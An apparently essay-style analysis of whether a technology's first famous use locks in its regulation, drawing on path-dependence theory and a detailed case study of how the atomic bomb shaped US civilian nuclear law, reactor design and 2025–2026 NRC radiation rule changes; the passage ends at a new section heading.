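# How a technology's first prominent uses shape the way it is regulated

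## What would it mean for a first use to fix a technology's regulation, and how could it happen?

Most technologies have many uses, but the public usually first learns of a technology through one. Newspaper readers learned of nuclear fission as a bomb in August 1945, years before any power station ran on it. Most people first encountered artificial intelligence (AI) as a chatbot. A technology's flagship use is the first application that makes it widely known to the public and lawmakers. People who debate technology policy often claim that the flagship use determines, for decades, what people fear about a technology and what its regulators look for. If that is right, officials may keep looking for the problems of chatbots long after the most serious risks of AI have begun to come from other uses.

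The American plants that made nuclear weapons are a small example of what the claim describes. From the 1940s the Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Department of Energy, ran weapons production and testing sites across the country and policed their own pollution. They continued to police themselves after Congress passed environmental statutes that expressly covered federal facilities, and contamination built up at dozens of sites. *Analyzing policy change*, a study of the plants, found almost no environmental protection there until the 1980s. Within a short period after that, the government accepted outside regulators, began to clean up the sites and let people it had previously excluded take part in decisions.

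Regulatory framing is the working answer, in law and official habit, to what a technology is, what can go wrong with it and who should deal with it. For some forty years the answer at the plants was roughly that they were a defence programme, that the danger was falling behind the Soviet Union, and that the agency in charge could handle everything else. "Fixing the regulation" of a technology can mean more than one thing, and the plants show why it helps to distinguish the meanings.

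A first use might most obviously fix public attitudes toward a technology. People who first heard of fission as a weapon may distrust reactors for reasons that have little to do with reactors. This is called attitude spillover, where information about one application changes opinion about another.

A first use might also fix legal triggers, the facts that bring a thing under a rule. A process-based rule depends on how a thing was made, so it may require a permit for a crop because the breeder moved a gene into it from another species. A product-based rule depends on what the thing is or does, so it may require a permit because the plant is toxic or likely to become a weed. If lawmakers choose a trigger with one application in mind, the rule will cover some later applications and miss others, regardless of public opinion about them.

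A first use can also fix the list of risks that officials notice. This list is harder to see because it is spread across inspection forms, reporting templates, research budgets and staff training. At the weapons plants, it lagged well behind the legal trigger. The statutes covered the sites on paper, but the people running them still treated pollution as a side issue. Public opinion had little influence, since the agencies kept the public at a distance.

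So evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. An opinion poll cannot show that a statute is stuck, and a statute can go unamended for fifty years even if the public stopped worrying about the technology long ago.

### Why being first could matter

Path dependence is a process in which early events narrow later options, so that present conditions alone cannot explain the outcome. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Pierson (2000) objected that his colleagues used the term for two different ideas. The loose meaning is only that earlier events affect later ones, which hardly anyone would deny. Pierson kept to the strict meaning, that each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder. Lock-in is the late stage of such a process, when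 changing course is much harder than it would have been at the start. *Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009), which is about firms and other organisations, makes it the last of three stages.

The simplest working model of the strict idea is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, return it with another of the same colour, and repeat. Red's share of the urn fluctuates at first and then settles, but at a different value each time you run the experiment, such as 8 percent in one run, 55 in the next and 93 in another. With this starting mix, every final share is equally likely.

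If the first draw is red, the urn holds two reds and one blue, and red's expected final share is 2/3. In an urn with r reds among n balls, the next draw is red with probability r/n, so the expected share after it is (r/n)·(r+1)/(n+1) + (1 − r/n)·r/(n+1), which simplifies to r/n. The present share is therefore always the best forecast of the final one.

If the first draw is red, the chance that red ends in the majority rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Among all the runs that end with red at some share x, a fraction x began with a red draw. All values of x were equally likely beforehand, so among the runs that began with red, the final share has density 2x. The area under that line between one half and one is 3/4.

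The same draw does almost nothing to an urn that is already full:

| Balls of each colour at the start | Red's expected final share after one red draw | Chance that red ends in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 (66.7%) | 75% |
| 10 | 11/21 (52.4%) | 59% |
| 100 | 101/201 (50.2%) | 53% |

In this model, the first draw matters only because the urn is nearly empty. If law works at all like this, a first use should matter most where a technology arrives with little existing law, few experts and no settled opinion. It should matter much less where law, expertise and opinion are already well established, as with a new painkiller, which enters a system that has been judging medicines for generations.

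Arthur, the economist whose work Pierson builds on, wanted to explain market share, or which of two rival products ends up with most of the customers. The urn suits that question well, but it has several problems as a model of regulation.

Legislatures can repeal laws, and a single statute can outweigh a thousand small administrative decisions, whereas balls in the urn all count the same and never leave. Pierson concedes that authority can force a change, citing Britain's move to metric units, which the government pushed through and a market would have struggled to bring about. He adds that this was an easy case because switching costs were fairly low and the difficulty was getting everyone to switch at once.

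Most rules, unlike market share, also can't take fractional values. A licensing law, for example, either covers a reactor or leaves it out. Pierson suspects that models with only two possible outcomes fit most social cases better than the urn, where the share of red can settle at a fraction such as 60 percent.

The urn model also leaves out backlash. Drawing red never makes blue more likely, but a first use that frightens people can produce a movement against it.

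The most important difference for the historical cases is that the first draw is pure luck, while the first use of a technology rarely is. Fission was first used in a bomb because governments at war paid for one. Those governments also had their own reasons to want secrecy and state control over anything nuclear. If the same circumstances produced both the first use and the rules, the first use may have had no effect on the rules, even though it came before them.

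### What would hold a framing in place

The urn's feedback is built into its rules. In a real political system, some other mechanism has to produce it, and there are several candidates.

The most developed account concerns institutions. Arthur listed four conditions under which a technology that gets ahead stays ahead: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and people's habit of backing whichever option they expect to win. Douglass North, also an economist, argued that institutions meet all four, and Pierson extended the argument to politics. A licensing agency could meet them too. It has to hire inspectors, develop tests and defend its early decisions in court, but after that, adding a similar rule costs little. Its staff and the companies' lawyers get good at the procedure. Insurers, courts and foreign governments adapt their own arrangements to it.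 Firms that expect the procedure to last design their next product around it, which helps it last.

Railways show how strongly other people's choices can influence a decision. According to the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, new lines have nearly always taken the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when the engineers wanted a different one. Similarly, in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, the economic historian David (1994) compared the channels and codes through which an organisation's members pass information to long-lived machinery, because the organisation cannot work without them and does not replace them lightly. A regulator's definitions, forms and test protocols are codes of this sort.

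Pierson thinks all this is worse in politics than in markets. A company with a poor product loses customers, but an agency with a poor rule seldom faces a rival agency. Politics has nothing like a price, so it is hard to tell which rule failed or what would have done better. Politicians who change a rule face the difficulties now, while the benefits go to whoever holds the office later. Pierson's example is David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 saw no point in using political capital on the distant deficits of Social Security, which were "some other guy's problem". People who design institutions also often make them hard to change on purpose, so that their opponents cannot undo the work after the next election. This theoretical argument gives good reasons to expect rules to be hard to change, but it doesn't measure how hard they are to change for any particular technology.

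It also covers only processes that reinforce themselves. *Path dependence in historical sociology* (Mahoney, 2000), as quoted in the blog post *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), separates two kinds of sequence. In a self-reinforcing sequence, an institutional pattern forms and then reproduces itself over a long period. In a reactive sequence, each event is a response to the one before, and the last may be very different from the first. A technology could, for instance, arrive to general enthusiasm, get a lenient regulator, suffer a scandal that the leniency allowed, and end up under strict law. The first use would have shaped that law by provoking the opposite of the leniency it first produced. The weapons plants look more like a reactive sequence than like an urn, because decades of self-policing caused the contamination, which then helped to bring in the outside regulators.

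Mahoney also requires the event at the start of the path to be contingent, meaning that earlier conditions do not explain it. Many loose claims about first uses would fail this condition. Calling the law on a technology path dependent requires tracing it back to the first use and also showing that the first use could well have been something else.

Public attention is another mechanism. A policy image is the mix of facts and feelings by which people commonly understand an issue. A policy venue is the body with authority over the issue, such as an agency, a committee, a court or a state legislature. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built a theory of policy change on how the two interact, with American nuclear power among their main cases. The image affects which venue seems natural. An agriculture committee seems right for pesticides when people see them as a way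 to grow more food, but a health or environment agency does when people see them as poison. The venue in turn affects which image prevails. For example, an agriculture committee hears mostly from farmers and manufacturers.

Their book outline, *Agendas and Instability proposal*, argues that every policy generates competing images, but that public attention tends to rest on only one at a time. A first use would then matter because it supplies the image that gets attention while lawmakers are choosing the venue. The outline also distinguishes issues that spread on a wave of enthusiasm from those that spread on a wave of criticism, using examples from nuclear power, tobacco and pesticides.

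But this theory predicts that the framing will hold for long quiet stretches and then break. Their 1991 article, in a passage reproduced on the web page *Subsystem collapse*, describes the "dramatic reversals in policy outcomes" that can follow when opponents move an issue to a different venue. *Analyzing policy change* explains the weapons plants this way. The framing there still looked permanent in 1975, but a closed group of officials lost control of the subject once its image and venue had both shifted.

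Analogy works faster than any of these. Officials facing something new usually ask which existing legal category it resembles, and each category comes with its own trigger, agency and remedies. If the first use makes one resemblance obvious, officials may settle on that category before anyone has thought about later uses. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the research organisation RAND, noted that people were already using comparisons between AI and earlier technologies to justify proposals for governing it. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others wanted openness like that of the internet, or a pause on some research, as in the early years of genetic engineering.

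This is good evidence that people argue by analogy, but poor evidence that the first use determines which analogy they choose. ChatGPT was by then the best-known AI system, but Altman's comparison with nuclear inspection was based on what AI might become, not on anything about a chatbot.

Vivid associations could also affect judgement directly, because people tend to judge how risky a thing is by the feeling its image arouses, a habit psychologists call the affect heuristic. Pierson argues that in complicated settings people interpret new information through the mental maps they already have, accepting what confirms the map and filtering out much of what does not, which might make a first impression hard to correct. He quotes the sociologist Karl Mannheim on how early impressions settle into a "natural view of the world".

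Pierson argues that mistaken beliefs survive in politics because feedback is slow and unclear, whereas a shopper who buys a bad kettle finds out within a week. He does not apply this to technology, but it implies that a first image should last longer for technologies people never handle, such as reactors, than for those they use every day. On that reasoning, people should be able to revise their image of chatbots fairly easily by using them, though daily use of one application may teach them little about others.

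Lastly, the first rules create groups with a stake in keeping them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes constituencies that gather around a technology and then obstruct its control. Similar groups probably form around rules and resist changes to them. A company that has paid for an expensive approval process has reason to want its competitors to pay too, campaigners build their organisations around the legal provisions they can use, and agencies defend their jurisdiction. Some of these groups also gain the power to write later rules in their own favour, which Pierson counts as a separate source of path dependence.

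Organisations of this kind can last a long time. Pierson cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who identified 58 voluntary associations since the 1830s that at some point enrolled more than 1 percent of Americans, or half a percent for single-sex associations. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least fifty years. Skocpol counted only groups that had grown very large, so her figures are evidence about how long big organisations survive, not about how often a new rule creates one.

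### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known statement of why timing matters in technology policy is Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments could change it easily, but nobody knows what it will do to society. As Collingridge put it, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the harm is plain, the technology is part of the economy and daily life, and so is hard to change. His example was the motor car. In 1908 its design and use were still easy to alter, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution it would cause.

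This may not strictly be a dilemma. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that it is not, and the passage it quotes from Collingridge's book gives that view some support, since it describes late control as costly and slow, which is not the same as impossible. Governments did eventually cut the pollution from cars, at a cost. Collingridge advised giving up on good predictions and preferring technologies and decisions that people can still correct after they have turned out badly.

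Collingridge's dilemma is about controlling technologies, but its reasoning also applies to how first uses shape rules. The people who write the first rules can choose almost any design, but they know least about which uses will matter. Ten or twenty years later, their successors know much more but have to deal with everyone who has adapted to the old design. A common response to Collingridge is to regulate early, while control is easy. But early rules are the most likely to be based on the technology's most prominent use, since lawmakers have little else to go on. Unless those rules are easy to revise, regulating early avoids the difficulty of late control only by locking in decisions made with little knowledge.

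### The case against lock-in

Some economists, however, think lock-in is rare and that people who consider it common are mistaking ordinary persistence for lock-in.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence by whether anything went wrong. In the first degree, an early choice persists but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left one morning and does so for life. In the second, someone makes the best choice the available information allows but may later regret it. Only the third is a real failure, because people could have known of a better option and had a feasible way to reach it, but did not take it. Liebowitz and Margolis complain that writers on the subject prove the harmless forms, which are everywhere, and then draw conclusions that only the harmful form would support.

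Liebowitz and Margolis test this on an example of Arthur's. Two technologies, A and B, both become more valuable as more people adopt them. The first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B, so picks A, and so does everyone afterwards, although B would be better for all of them once more than thirty had joined. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the result depends on what the adopters know. If they know the payoffs and expect many others to adopt, they will choose B from the start. If nobody knows the payoffs, nobody makes an avoidable mistake. An avoidable mistake requires someone who knows that B is better but cannot profit from that knowledge, and many people in markets try to profit from such knowledge. For example, the owner of B can subsidise the early adopters and earn the money back from the later ones.

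They also dispute the field's favourite anecdote, in which the VHS video cassette beat the superior Betamax through an early lead. On their account, Sony's Betamax had the lead. It went on sale in April 1975 and had the American market nearly to itself for almost two years. The two machines were technically very close, but the VHS cassette was larger and held more tape. When RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine in the summer of 1977, VHS overtook Betamax in the United States within months. If anything, Betamax was a first mover that lost because customers wanted enough recording time for films and football games.

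The same objection applies to regulation. A statute may stay in force for half a century because it is tolerable and nobody would gain much by replacing it, so its age doesn't show that lawmakers are locked into it. In political science, *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* similarly argues that scholars have stretched the term so far that they diagnose path dependence in far too many institutions.

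Two replies seem to me to survive, though they rescue less than enthusiasts for lock-in would like.

Pierson argues that correcting a mistake depends on ownership. The owner of a better video format can pay people to adopt it, because the owner will collect the profit. But nobody owns a better way of licensing reactors. A reformer cannot patent it or raise venture capital against the gains, which would go to everyone, including people who did nothing to help. So even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right that the profit motive corrects mistakes in product markets, that motive is mostly missing in law.

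David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, disputes the definition of lock-in. He uses the term for a system that will not leave its current state without an outside shock, whether that state is good, bad or no worse than the others. Liebowitz and Margolis reserve their serious category for cases in which everybody would gain by moving, even after the full cost of the move. David says examples are scarce because rational people would not stay in such a situation for long. The test also takes the cost of moving as given, when a better choice at the start might have avoided much of it. His example is the repair of old software before the year 2000, when the cost of fixing date formats was partly one that earlier decisions had deferred. Amendments, exemptions and guidance notes could be similar repairs to earlier decisions in law, and a regulator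 that constantly issues them may look more adaptable than it is.

David's reply also has a weakness, because almost any stable arrangement counts as lock-in if lock-in can be harmless and can end whenever a large enough shock arrives. His definition is enough for asking whether a first use fixed a framing. But showing that the framing did harm also requires identifying a particular risk that officials missed or a particular use that they blocked, and giving some reason to think that a different start would have gone better.

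### Three tests for the historical cases

Because the mechanisms are all plausible, they can make any sequence of events look like cause and effect. Three checks help to separate cases in which a first use influenced regulation from those in which it merely came first.

Timing is one way to test whether a first use shaped a technology's regulation. If officials, scientists or novelists had settled on a way of seeing the technology before its first famous use, that use can at most have confirmed their view. Bills, committee reports and newspaper stories from before the event can show whether they had. The gap between the first use and the rules also matters. If strict rules came twenty years after the first use but six months after an accident, the accident is the more likely cause.

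Another test is to compare countries. Several countries often meet a technology through the same first use, and if they then write very different rules, the first use did not determine the rules. Differences in their courts, parties or industries must explain at least part of the outcome. Similar rules are weaker evidence that the first use mattered, because governments also copy one another and respond to the same hazards, such as a substance's toxicity. The test may also give different results for public attitudes, triggers for regulation and the risks officials notice, since people in two countries can share a fear and still live under quite different laws.

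The last is reversal, or what it took to change course. If a legislature altered the framing by ordinary amendment when someone asked, the lock-in was weak. David's example of a harder reversal is American telephone regulation. Microwave transmission, which arrived in the 1950s, undermined the old regime from outside, eventually leading to the break-up of AT&T and more liberal rules. The change took a new technology and decades, and David treats it as the sort of shock that his definition of lock-in requires.

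When nobody has tried to reverse a framing, it is hardest to tell whether the resulting rule persists because everyone is stuck with it or because it suits everyone. The most useful evidence is therefore a serious attempt at change that failed, along with a record of who stopped it and what they stood to lose.

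## Did the atomic bomb fix the law of civilian nuclear power?

Nuclear power should be the easiest case for the claim that a technology's first prominent uses shape its regulation. Most people learned of fission from the destruction of Hiroshima. No body of law covered it at the time, and Congress wrote one within a year. With so little earlier opinion or law to offset it, the bomb should have had a strong influence on the rules that followed.

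The bomb closely shaped the law for eight years. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave it a virtual monopoly over nuclear technology. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), published by the present regulator, describes an Act that acknowledged peaceful uses only in passing and emphasized secrecy and weapons production. Private firms had no route to commercial use and could not see most of the technical data they would have needed.

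Congress then reversed course with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened much of the data, let private companies build and run reactors under licence, and made a commercial nuclear industry a national goal. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would win what one AEC commissioner called a "nuclear power race" and draw other countries to its side. They also wanted a beneficial use of nuclear energy to set beside the hydrogen bomb. In a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower described the horror of nuclear war and then promised that the same force could become "a great boon". Electricity was a lesser reason, since forecasts showed no immediate need for reactors.

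Fear of nuclear weapons influenced the 1954 Act by making officials keener on reactors and more anxious not to burden the companies that might build them, the opposite of what people usually assume. In 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby worried that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the new industry before it got started.

The Act left the AEC with three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock judge that these proved incompatible within one agency, and that the AEC gradually lost public trust on safety because it put weapons and promotion first. An early sign came in 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie. The AEC granted the construction permit despite reservations from its panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

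### Which parts came from the weapons programme

| Feature of the law | Where it came from | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Government monopoly and secret data | Weapons programme | Congress ended the monopoly and opened much of the data in 1954 |
| One agency for weapons, promotion and safety | Weapons programme, stretched to cover an industry in 1954 | Congress split the agency in 1974 |
| A single joint committee of Congress | Weapons programme | Congress abolished it in 1977 |
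| Coverage of radioactive materials according to how they were made | Weapons programme | Congress widened it in 2005 |
| A construction permit, then an operating licence | Ordinary industrial regulation | Still available, alongside a combined licence |
| Environmental impact statements | General environmental law of 1970 | Still required |

The two-step licence for reactors owed little to the bomb. American broadcasters had needed a construction permit and then a station licence since 1927. The arrangement was also practical for the AEC, because reactor engineering was too unsettled for universal standards. The AEC could issue a permit on "reasonable assurance" of safety and settle the open questions while the company built the plant.

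The bomb only partly explains the AEC's double duty to promote and regulate nuclear power. The AEC held both jobs because the weapons programme had given it the laboratories, the fuel and nearly all the experts. But the bomb doesn't explain why American aviation regulators also had a duty to promote their industry until 1996.

The weapons programme most clearly shaped which materials fell under federal law. The 1946 Act covered "byproduct material", meaning radioactive material that came from producing or using fissionable material, since those were the processes the government was running. That definition left out radium, which doctors had used for decades, and isotopes from particle accelerators. A hospital could therefore hold two similarly hazardous sources, one under federal control because it came from a reactor and the other under whatever rules the state had. Fear that terrorists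 would use radioactive sources led Congress to close most of the gap in 2005. The process-based rule had lasted 59 years, largely because few people outside the field had reason to notice it.

### What the submarine did to reactor design

Military use had its most lasting effect on reactor hardware, through the submarine rather than the bomb. The reactors that made plutonium for the bomb at Hanford, in Washington State, used graphite to slow their neutrons. American utilities instead bought light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both slows the neutrons and carries away the heat.

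*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) traced the choice of light water to the US Navy, which had developed it heavily for submarines. Although the AEC wanted more research first, Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, adapted a reactor planned for an aircraft carrier into the first large American civilian plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. By the end of 1960, the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had another 33 under construction. Its two main contractors, Westinghouse and General Electric, had finished or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe, a record that developers of other designs could not match.

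The contractors then built on their advantage by offering turnkey contracts, which fixed the price in advance and left the builder to absorb any overrun. General Electric's Oyster Creek plant, announced in 1963, was projected to produce electricity at 60 percent below the cost that the AEC had quoted a year earlier. Utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. American subsidies in Europe covered only reactor types already tested in the United States, which helped the same two firms abroad. When Europeans gave up their own gas-cooled designs, American utilities took this as evidence for light water, and their orders then reassured the Europeans. Yet in 1968 the largest light-water reactor with a year of operating experience produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926.

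Cowan considers light water inferior to some of its rivals, but the finding that the Navy's head start decided the market is much better supported. Reactors that used heavy water, in which the hydrogen is the isotope deuterium, ran more of the time, but the comparison did not adjust for differences in national regulation. Cost estimates from 1954 also gave little reason to expect light water to be inferior. They put the two light-water types at 6.4 and 6.8 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, a fast breeder at 6.5 and a sodium-cooled graphite reactor at 10.3, and the engineer who collected them thought that even the widest gap might be within the margin of error. On Liebowitz and Margolis's scale, the choice of light water looks like second-degree path dependence, a reasonable choice that people may later regret.

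A design also gets locked in differently from a legal framing. Each plant built made the next one cheaper, by 12 percent after the first plant and a further 4 percent after the second, according to one estimate that Cowan cites. A rival design has to match those savings, and the owners of existing plants will run them for decades even if opinion turns against the design. Congress faced no such obstacle in 1954, when it undid the central policy of 1946 in one statute and had no commercial plants to scrap. But a utility that disliked light-water reactors could legally buy another type, whereas nobody could opt out of the AEC.

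Each kind of lock-in can reinforce the other. Once nearly every applicant had a light-water design, regulators wrote their detailed rules around it. The rules on emergency core cooling, for example, cover what happens when a water-cooled core loses its water, so a company with a gas-cooled or salt-cooled reactor had to seek exemptions or argue by analogy. Ho Nieh, chair of the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), made a similar point in the American Nuclear Society article *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, describing the old rules as ones for licensing "the first wave of nuclear reactors" of the 1960s and 1970s. Part 53, which the NRC completed in 2026, is an alternative set of licensing rules that does not assume a particular design.

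Law can also give one design a lead over others. A rule that the NRC finished in October 2026 lets companies support a commercial application with evidence from demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised. Applicants must still show that they meet the civilian requirements, but a design that the military chooses to test could reach the commercial market with some of its safety case already written, similar to what happened with the submarine reactor.

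### How nuclear power lost its favourable image

If the bomb had fixed the image of civilian nuclear power, coverage in the 1950s should have been hostile. To measure its tone, Baumgartner and Jones, the theorists of policy image and venue, took the titles of articles on civilian nuclear power listed in the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of general magazines, and coded each as positive, negative or neutral. A title counted as positive, roughly, if an industry leader would be pleased to see it. They also counted congressional hearings, noted which committees held them and coded their tone.

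Titles of magazine articles on nuclear power were mostly favourable in the 1950s and mostly unfavourable by the early 1970s. Congressional hearings became more frequent and more critical, and they spread to other committees from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nearly controlled the subject. Coding titles is a crude method, since a title can mislead about its article and magazine editors are not the public, but it still provides good evidence against the simple story that Hiroshima made reactors unpopular from the start. Within months of the bombing, the physicist Alvin Weinberg told senators that atomic power "can cure as well as kill", and *Newsweek* reported ideas for atomic aeroplanes and home power plants.

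Nuclear power's public image and the venues that handled it changed in the same few years, so the data cannot show whether bad coverage brought in new committees and courts or whether disputes there produced the bad coverage. Baumgartner and Jones expect both effects, each reinforcing the other.

*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) traces the same change through licensing records. The triangle was made up of the utilities, the AEC and the Joint Committee, each of which benefited from the arrangement. Opponents of particular plants found ways around it, the most important of which was a lawsuit over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to write its own environmental impact statements under a recent statute that covered the whole federal government. The AEC, which had two new Nixon appointees, chose not to appeal.

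Construction permit reviews averaged 14 months before the ruling, 40 months for applications pending when the court ruled, and 33 months for later ones. The average for operating licences rose from 21 months to 46 for plants under review at the time. Benson warns against attributing all of the increase to the court, because reviews were already getting longer in the late 1960s. State governments mattered too. A one-standard-deviation increase in a state's participation was associated with a 9 percent longer wait for an operating licence, and from the 1970s more liberal states were more likely to intervene.

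The delays may have made plants somewhat safer. Benson found that a 1 percent longer review for an operating licence was associated with 0.4 percent fewer reported safety incidents once the plant was running, though the method cannot show that the longer review caused the reduction.

The AEC lost the rest of its standing during public hearings on emergency core cooling, which began in 1972 and lasted about eighteen months. Critics accused it of hiding its engineers' doubts and intimidating dissenters. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the NRC, which opened in 1975. Its weapons and promotional work went to a separate agency and later to the Department of Energy, so the weapons plants continued to regulate themselves after civilian reactors had an outside regulator.

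The bomb did play an indirect part in this story. Activists attacked the AEC for secrecy and for rule by a small circle of experts. Congress had carried both habits over from the weapons programme by leaving the same agency in charge of civilian regulation. These habits had sheltered the industry in the 1950s, but in the 1970s they gave its opponents some of their best arguments. Mahoney's term for this pattern is a reactive sequence.

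### The radiation rule in 2025 and 2026

The NRC is attempting the largest revision of its radiation rules in decades. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which calls for a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations and for American nuclear capacity to grow from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The order singled out two ideas for reconsideration.

The linear no-threshold model, which regulators have used since the 1950s, assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. The requirement to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, is based on this model. If any amount of radiation carries some risk, it makes sense to keep reducing doses below the legal limit as long as the cost is reasonable.

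The bomb has a direct connection to this part of the law. Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* lists studies of atomic bomb survivors among the sources of the linear model. But the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which helped develop ALARA, began in 1928 with X-rays and radium. Even without Hiroshima, regulators would have worried about small doses, though they would have had much less data.

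On 1 July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) and manage them by fixed thresholds instead. Americans receive an average of about 620 millirem (thousandths of a rem) a year from all sources (Pappas 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*; McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*).

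| Annual dose | Current rules | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a member of the public | 100 | 100 |
| Level below which operators need not try to reduce public doses | None | 25 |
| Standard for radioactive emissions, at the plant boundary | 10 | 25 |
| Objective for wastewater | 3 | Replaced by the 25 threshold |
| Limit for an adult worker | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Between 25 and 100 millirem, an operator could use a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a reduction was worthwhile. Nieh told reporters that the standards for workers and the public "are not changing". The main limits do stay the same, but the NRC's proposed text also includes a procedure for letting workers exceed certain annual limits if their totals over several years stay within bounds, and it allows case-by-case variances from the public limit.

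The linear model can be used to estimate the size of the change. The NRC calculated that 100 millirem a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent. Under the linear model, 25 millirem a year would add a quarter as much risk, about 0.09 percentage points, or one extra death among roughly 1,100 people who received that dose every year of their lives. At 3 millirem, it would be one in about 9,500. If there is a threshold above these doses, there would be no extra deaths. Nobody can settle this by counting cancers near a power station, because any extra deaths would be too few to detect when one in five people die of cancer anyway.

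Supporters of the proposal mostly argue that ALARA has stopped working as written. The health physicist Emily Caffrey told Pappas that operators drove doses as low as they could, and "the 'reasonable' part got lost". Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, called ALARA a "moving target". The rule can also do harm. Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave McDermott the example of a worker who wears full protective gear and a respirator to avoid a small dose, and risks heat stress that could be worse. The industry also argues that companies will keep doses down without being told to, because high-radiation areas are slow and expensive to work in.

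Opponents doubt that last point. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, noted that actual public doses are now well under 25 millirem and saw no clear reason for them to stay there without regulatory pressure. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists wants the NRC to repair ALARA, which already allows trade-offs against cost. Higley also worries about workers, whose 5,000-millirem limit is two and a half times the average that the international commission recommends. That limit has mattered little only because ALARA kept actual doses far below it.

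The benefits look modest. The NRC itself estimates the saving to industry at $9.53 million a year, which Pappas compares with more than $30 billion for a single plant. The NRC's better argument is about clarity for companies designing new, smaller reactors, but its analysis does not estimate the dollar value of that clarity.

The rule appears to have still been pending in early December. The NRC said in July that it expected to finish in the coming months, and the rule was still a proposal when Brumfiel (2026) covered it at the end of August in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. Other changes under the same order have moved faster. In November, the NRC issued a rule limiting the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that the AEC overrode in 1956, to new designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines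 Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

### Timing, other countries and reversal

Judging by timing, the bomb explains the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 better than it explains later law. Even the Act may not have been a response to the public's first sight of the bomb. The government had kept fission secret and under its own control since the Manhattan Project began in 1942, so Congress was largely continuing wartime arrangements. Strict civilian regulation arrived around 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. Most of the change came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people regard as the turning point.

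Other countries learned of fission from the same bombs but regulated it differently. Britain set up a separate inspectorate to license commercial reactors in 1960, after a fire at its Windscale plutonium works, while the United States kept promotion and safety regulation in one agency until 1974. Japan is a more telling comparison because it is the only country to have suffered nuclear attack. Benson cites a 1995 study that compared Japanese and American nuclear policy and attributed the fierceness of the American dispute to the constitution, which gives opponents many points at which to block a decision. If memory of the bomb were the main cause, the dispute should have been fiercer in Japan.

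Later changes to the law are mixed evidence on whether the bomb fixed it. Congress took eight years to end the government monopoly and another twenty to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its safety regulation. It made both changes by ordinary statute, and the provisions most closely tied to the bomb were among the first to go. The odd definition of byproduct material lasted much longer, but there is little sign that anyone fought hard to keep it.

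The attempt to drop the linear model comes closest, among the cases here, to a serious attempt at change that failed. The President's order said that the model lacked a sound scientific basis. The NRC kept the model even though its chairman supports the order, saying that no "consensus-supported" alternative was ready for use in regulation. The lack of a replacement is a real switching cost of the kind Pierson describes. But the NRC had little to gain by defending the model against the White House, and recent large studies of nuclear workers also find that low doses raise the risk of cancer. The simplest explanation for the model's survival is therefore that it still fits the evidence better than the available alternatives.

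## Did the bomb fix what people feel about nuclear power?

Congress removed most of the bomb's influence from American nuclear law within about thirty years. Its influence on public feeling could have lasted longer, since Congress can't change feelings by amending a law, and many writers on nuclear power assume that it did. One of them, K. R. Smith, wrote in 1988 that nuclear energy was "born in war, and first revealed to the world in horror", and that the connection was firmly embedded in people's minds. If Smith was right, the fear of nuclear power should date from 1945 and have changed little since.

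### Ten thousand answers about nuclear waste

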